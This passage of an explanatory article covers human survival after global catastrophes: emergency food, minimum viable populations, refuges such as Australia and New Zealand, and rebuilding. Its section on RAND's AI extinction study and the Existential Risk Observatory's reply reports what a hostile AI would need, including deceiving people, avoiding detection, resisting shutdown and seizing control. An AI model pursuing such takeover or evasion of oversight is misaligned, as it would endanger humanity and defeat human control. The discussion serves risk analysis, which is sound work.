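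That study assumes that all other infrastructure is undamaged, and producing most of these foods requires it. Factories that turn gas into protein need electricity and spare parts, so they could help greatly in a nuclear winter but very little if the grid had failed. The options for infrastructure loss are simpler and less well tested. Moersdorf and colleagues mention extracting nutrients from leaves, while Jehn and colleagues suggest fitting cargo ships with sails and running engines on gas made from wood.

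The number of deaths would also depend on what caused the failure. After a pandemic, the power stations and factories would still be standing, so survivors could restart some of them once enough trained people felt safe to work. Repairs could take much longer if a solar storm had destroyed hundreds of large transformers. A pandemic might therefore not cause the full second-year losses, although it would leave fewer people to bring in the harvest.

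The main doubt about all these plans is whether anyone could carry them out in time. ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* points out that famines often happen where food exists but the people who need it can't get it. Rich people and countries might hoard what they have. One export ban can lead to others, because governments that expect to lose their imports stop selling. Countries could agree in advance to keep trading, but no one can be sure they would honour the agreement while their own people were going hungry. Rationing would also be much harder without phones, computers or card payments.

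Delivering enough grain to feed a city is a smaller task than it may seem. One person would need about 0.55 kg a day to get 1,911 kcal, so a city of ten million would need about 5,500 tonnes a day, or 220 25-tonne lorry loads. People would also need clean water and fuel to cook the grain. A government could plausibly organise this if it had already chosen depots and set aside diesel. If it started planning only after the power failed, it might have to finish within about three days, before the shops emptied.

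## Would anyone survive, and where?

Even the worst famine estimate above, for a war between the United States and Russia, leaves roughly a billion people alive. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it eliminated virtually everyone in every environment where people live and left any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a claim of extinction must also explain why adaptation and attempts to stop the disaster would fail everywhere, because evidence that a disaster could be enormous does not show this.

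### The last people to be reached

The people a spreading threat has not yet reached tend to meet fewer others than most people do, and many of them live far from cities and airports. They have also had time to hear about the threat, and a village that learns half of the nearest city has died has good reason to turn visitors away.

Suppose a threat comes in waves and each wave kills 90% of the people still alive. Seven waves would leave 830 people. If every wave after the first killed only half, because the survivors were harder to reach, seven waves would leave 13 million.

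Distance and warning protect people mainly from threats that other people carry. They would help much less against mirror bacteria in the soil or a change in the atmosphere. An isolated place can also run out of things it can't make. At a polar research station, for example, a missed supply ship could be as dangerous as the disease.

### How small could a population get?

A minimum viable population is the smallest one that has a chosen chance of lasting for a chosen time. Geneticists approach the question through inbreeding. In a small population, variants of genes disappear by chance when the few people who carry them have no children. The share of genetic variety lost in each generation is about

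1 / (2Nₑ)

where Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose variety at the same rate. With an Nₑ of 50, the loss is 1% per generation, or 18% over 20 generations, which is about 500 years for humans. With an Nₑ of 500, the loss over the same period is only 2%.

These two numbers make up the "50/500 rule", a common guide to what a species needs in the short and long term. Some geneticists now recommend 100 and 1,000. The headcount has to be larger than the effective size, because not everyone has children and numbers fluctuate. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an estimate, based on 102 species, that the effective size averages about a tenth of the headcount. At that ratio, the original rule would require 500 people in the short term and 5,000 in the long term, and the stricter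 one twice as many. A human group in which most adults had children might manage with fewer.

Other researchers simulate births, deaths and accidents, and their answers depend heavily on what they count as survival. In a simulated Mars settlement described in *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth*, 22 people were enough at the start, but the settlement only had to keep at least ten people, apart from brief dips, for 28 years. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* cites simulations over many generations in which a group needed more than 98 people. A study of 102 vertebrate populations put the average minimum at about 7,300 adults for a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations, or about a thousand years for humans. In the Neanderthal model in *Living on the edge*, a population is treated as extinct once it falls below 5,000, but that threshold is an assumption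 of the model.

Real human groups have recovered from much smaller numbers. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* gives the lowest recorded population for each of 128 Amazonian peoples that survived contact with outsiders. The median was 108 people, with a range of 2 to 3,086. Three apparently recovered from fewer than ten people, while others had only a handful of members left and seemed close to disappearing. The sample leaves out every group that died out after contact, so it shows that recovery from about a hundred people is possible but not that it is likely. Some survivors could also marry into neighbouring peoples, which the last humans on Earth could not do.

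Records of endangered animals include species that died out as well as those that recovered. *Inevitable fates?* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026) examined 141 bird and mammal species that had fallen below 50 wild individuals at some point since 1950. When people helped directly, for example by controlling predators or breeding animals in captivity, 61% of species recovered to at least 100. Without such help, 2% recovered to that level and 37% went extinct. The Mauritius kestrel recovered from four wild birds to several hundred. Conservationists did not choose species at random, so some of the difference may be due to their choosing those that looked easiest to save. The last humans would have no outside help, but they could do some of this work themselves, such as storing food and avoiding marriages between close relatives.

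A few hundred people might therefore be enough with luck, and several thousand would be much safer. Even 10,000 is only about one person in 830,000 alive today. But the survivors would have to find one another. Five thousand people scattered in 500 groups of ten, with no contact between groups, would be 500 separate populations, and the scattering that saved them could later prevent their recovery.

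### RAND's extinction scenarios

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examines whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, writes in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. The team then tried to disprove this hypothesis.

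They examined three threats. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the verdicts.

| Threat | Verdict | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Too many people in too many places |
| Pathogens | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but the team could not rule it out | Communities that isolate themselves |
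| Deliberate overheating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Hiding such a huge effort |

The third verdict comes close to refuting the hypothesis. Dispersal offers little protection when everyone shares one atmosphere.

In all three scenarios, the team concluded, AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
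- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers, as self-sufficient AI could

Vermeer thinks an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. He accepts that someone could plausibly create an AI system with all of them, perhaps without meaning to. But he opposes stopping AI development as a precaution, because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain.

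RAND's hypothesis was hard to refute because it used the word "conclusively", and a scenario could be quite likely to end in extinction without being conclusive. The requirement that AI must want extinction also comes from the three threats the team chose. Mirror bacteria, if they could spread as some scientists fear, would need no objective. The report acknowledges that several threats together would be more dangerous than one, and that people who survived the first catastrophe would be far more vulnerable to the next.

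### When there is no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, replied that RAND should have examined how an AI system might take control rather than how it might kill everyone. Those who seize power rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI system might likewise take control after killing few people or none. It could then cause extinction by any means and at any pace, so the difficulty of killing everyone quickly would offer little reassurance.

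Without a deadline for extinction, even a small yearly risk would add up. If people who had lost control of the system faced a constant 0.1% risk of extinction each year, they would have a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. But the risk need not stay constant, and it could fall to zero if the system had no reason to harm people or if people regained control.

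RAND's study therefore addresses whether an AI attack could kill everyone while people were still free to hide, resist and repair the damage. The Observatory's reply concerns what could happen after they had lost that freedom, so both can be right. A takeover would make secrecy, one of RAND's four requirements, much less important, and it might bring control of physical systems, which is another. A deliberate killing would still require an AI system with that objective, and the reply gives no reason to expect a ruling system to have it. A loss of control could instead end in permanent disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki treat as a separate outcome from extinction. People would survive and might even prosper, but they could never regain influence over their future.

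The reply also assumes that AI can take control in the first place. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the systems it assessed incapable of this. According to Axios, they would have had to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That assessment dates from early in a year of very fast progress. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Earlier forecasts that Vermeer cites were often between 0% and 10% for the whole period to 2100. These estimates reflect how worried informed people are, but they are judgements and can't settle whether either argument is right.

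### Different refuges for different disasters

Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on which places would cope best with disasters that people could still hide from. The review covered nuclear war, asteroids, huge volcanic eruptions, pandemics, and long power failures caused by solar storms, cyberattacks or electromagnetic pulses. The researchers found no place that resists every kind of catastrophe.

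Australia showed resilience to the widest range of disasters. It exports food, has many climates and a good industrial base, and lies in the Southern Hemisphere, where a nuclear winter would probably be milder. But it imports fuel, medicine and fertiliser, and its alliance with the United States could make it a target in a nuclear war. New Zealand and Japan were the only other countries with some evidence of resilience to all three broad kinds of disaster: loss of sunlight, loss of infrastructure, and a pandemic.

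The features that help in one disaster often do harm in another.

| Feature | How it helps | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Keeps disease out | Puts fuel, spare parts and help out of reach |
| High-yield farming | Provides a bigger food surplus | Fails without fertiliser and pesticides |
| A modern, connected power grid | Lets neighbours support one another | Is more exposed to cyberattacks and may have no manual controls |
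| A large industrial base | Can switch to making emergency foods | Depends on long supply chains |

Good government, low inequality and social trust had few such drawbacks. They appeared as strengths in every category, and people can change them, unlike a country's location.

These findings are not a ranking, because a single mention in one document was enough for a feature to count, and Jehn and colleagues inferred some countries' strengths themselves. They note that a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand, so other countries, such as Uruguay, may look weaker only because few people have studied them. Matt Boyd, a member of that group, co-wrote the review.

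The review also sets a higher standard than survival, because it looks for places where a society could keep its critical functions going. A few thousand survivors anywhere might be enough to prevent extinction, and no single refuge has to withstand every disaster as long as at least one refuge survives each of them. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands, for example, lack the industry to sustain a modern economy alone, but they grow more food than they need, and some of their people could continue a traditional way of life.

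### New Zealand's diesel

COVID-19 showed how much isolation can help. Jehn and colleagues cite excess death rates of 65 per 100,000 people on islands and 194 elsewhere, even though islands generally scored worse on measures of health security. Places that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, while places that didn't had 167 excess deaths per 100,000.

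New Zealand was one of the successes, but it stopped only travellers. Ships kept bringing fuel and medicine, and its vaccines came from abroad. Isolation conflicts little with trade while foreign factories and refineries still work, because goods can cross a border with very little human contact, but the conflict becomes severe when those suppliers fail.

New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so all its petrol, diesel and jet fuel arrives by sea. Since 2025 the law has required fuel companies to hold at least 21 days' worth of diesel. If that stock went only to farms and food lorries, and they used a tenth of the country's normal diesel, it would last 210 days, which might cover one harvest. The country could then try to make biodiesel from oilseed crops in factories that now refine cooking oil, but farmers would have to sow enough in time, and the factories would need power and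 spare parts.

Other shortages would arrive more slowly. New Zealand makes some of its own nitrogen fertiliser, and the phosphorus already in its soils could last for years or decades, though medicines could run out much sooner. New Zealand normally grows far more food than its five million people eat, so it could lose much of its output without mass starvation if people could still transport the food. Losing fuel imports could therefore destroy much of the country's modern economy and kill many people without coming close to killing everyone there.

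### Could the survivors rebuild?

Exponential growth would also help the survivors. If 99% of humanity died and the remaining 83 million people increased by 1% a year, the population would return to 8.3 billion in about 460 years. Starting from 8,300 people, it would take about 1,400 years. The growth rate matters more than the starting number. At 0.1% a year, recovery from 8,300 people would take almost 14,000 years, and before 1700 the world's population grew by well under 0.1% a year on average.

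Survivors would inherit food, materials and knowledge. Grain stocks that could feed everyone alive today for about six months hold enough energy to feed 83 million people for 48 years, so the grain would spoil long before they could eat it all. Buildings, tools and billions of tonnes of refined steel would remain, along with seeds and livestock bred over thousands of years. Survivors would also have books and know that vaccines, electric motors and synthetic fertiliser are possible. Their ancestors invented farming independently in several parts of the world without any of this.

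One reason for pessimism is that survivors could lose technical skills. Workers' unwritten knowledge would die with them, and a group of a few thousand could not support specialists in everything because most people would have to grow food. Their children might learn little about machines that nobody could repair, and the knowledge could fade within a few generations even if the books lasted. Large libraries would be useless to people who couldn't reach them or had no time to read.

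A shortage of easily extracted fuel might be another obstacle, but it would probably slow an industrial recovery more than prevent it. Industry first grew on cheap coal, and earlier generations have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to extract. But some large coal deposits still lie near the surface, and survivors could use wood, rivers and wind. They would also need less energy for metals, because melting scrap steel takes much less energy than making steel from ore.

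Which of these arguments holds would depend largely on how many people survived and what caused the disaster. Tens of millions of survivors would include engineers, doctors and farmers of every kind, and after a pandemic they would find most of their equipment undamaged. A few thousand people in a ruined climate would have neither advantage. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery doesn't have to mean restoring today's civilisation, and a farming society with some machines could last for a very long time. The most dangerous period would probably be the first few generations, when a bad harvest or another epidemic could kill a large share of the remaining population.
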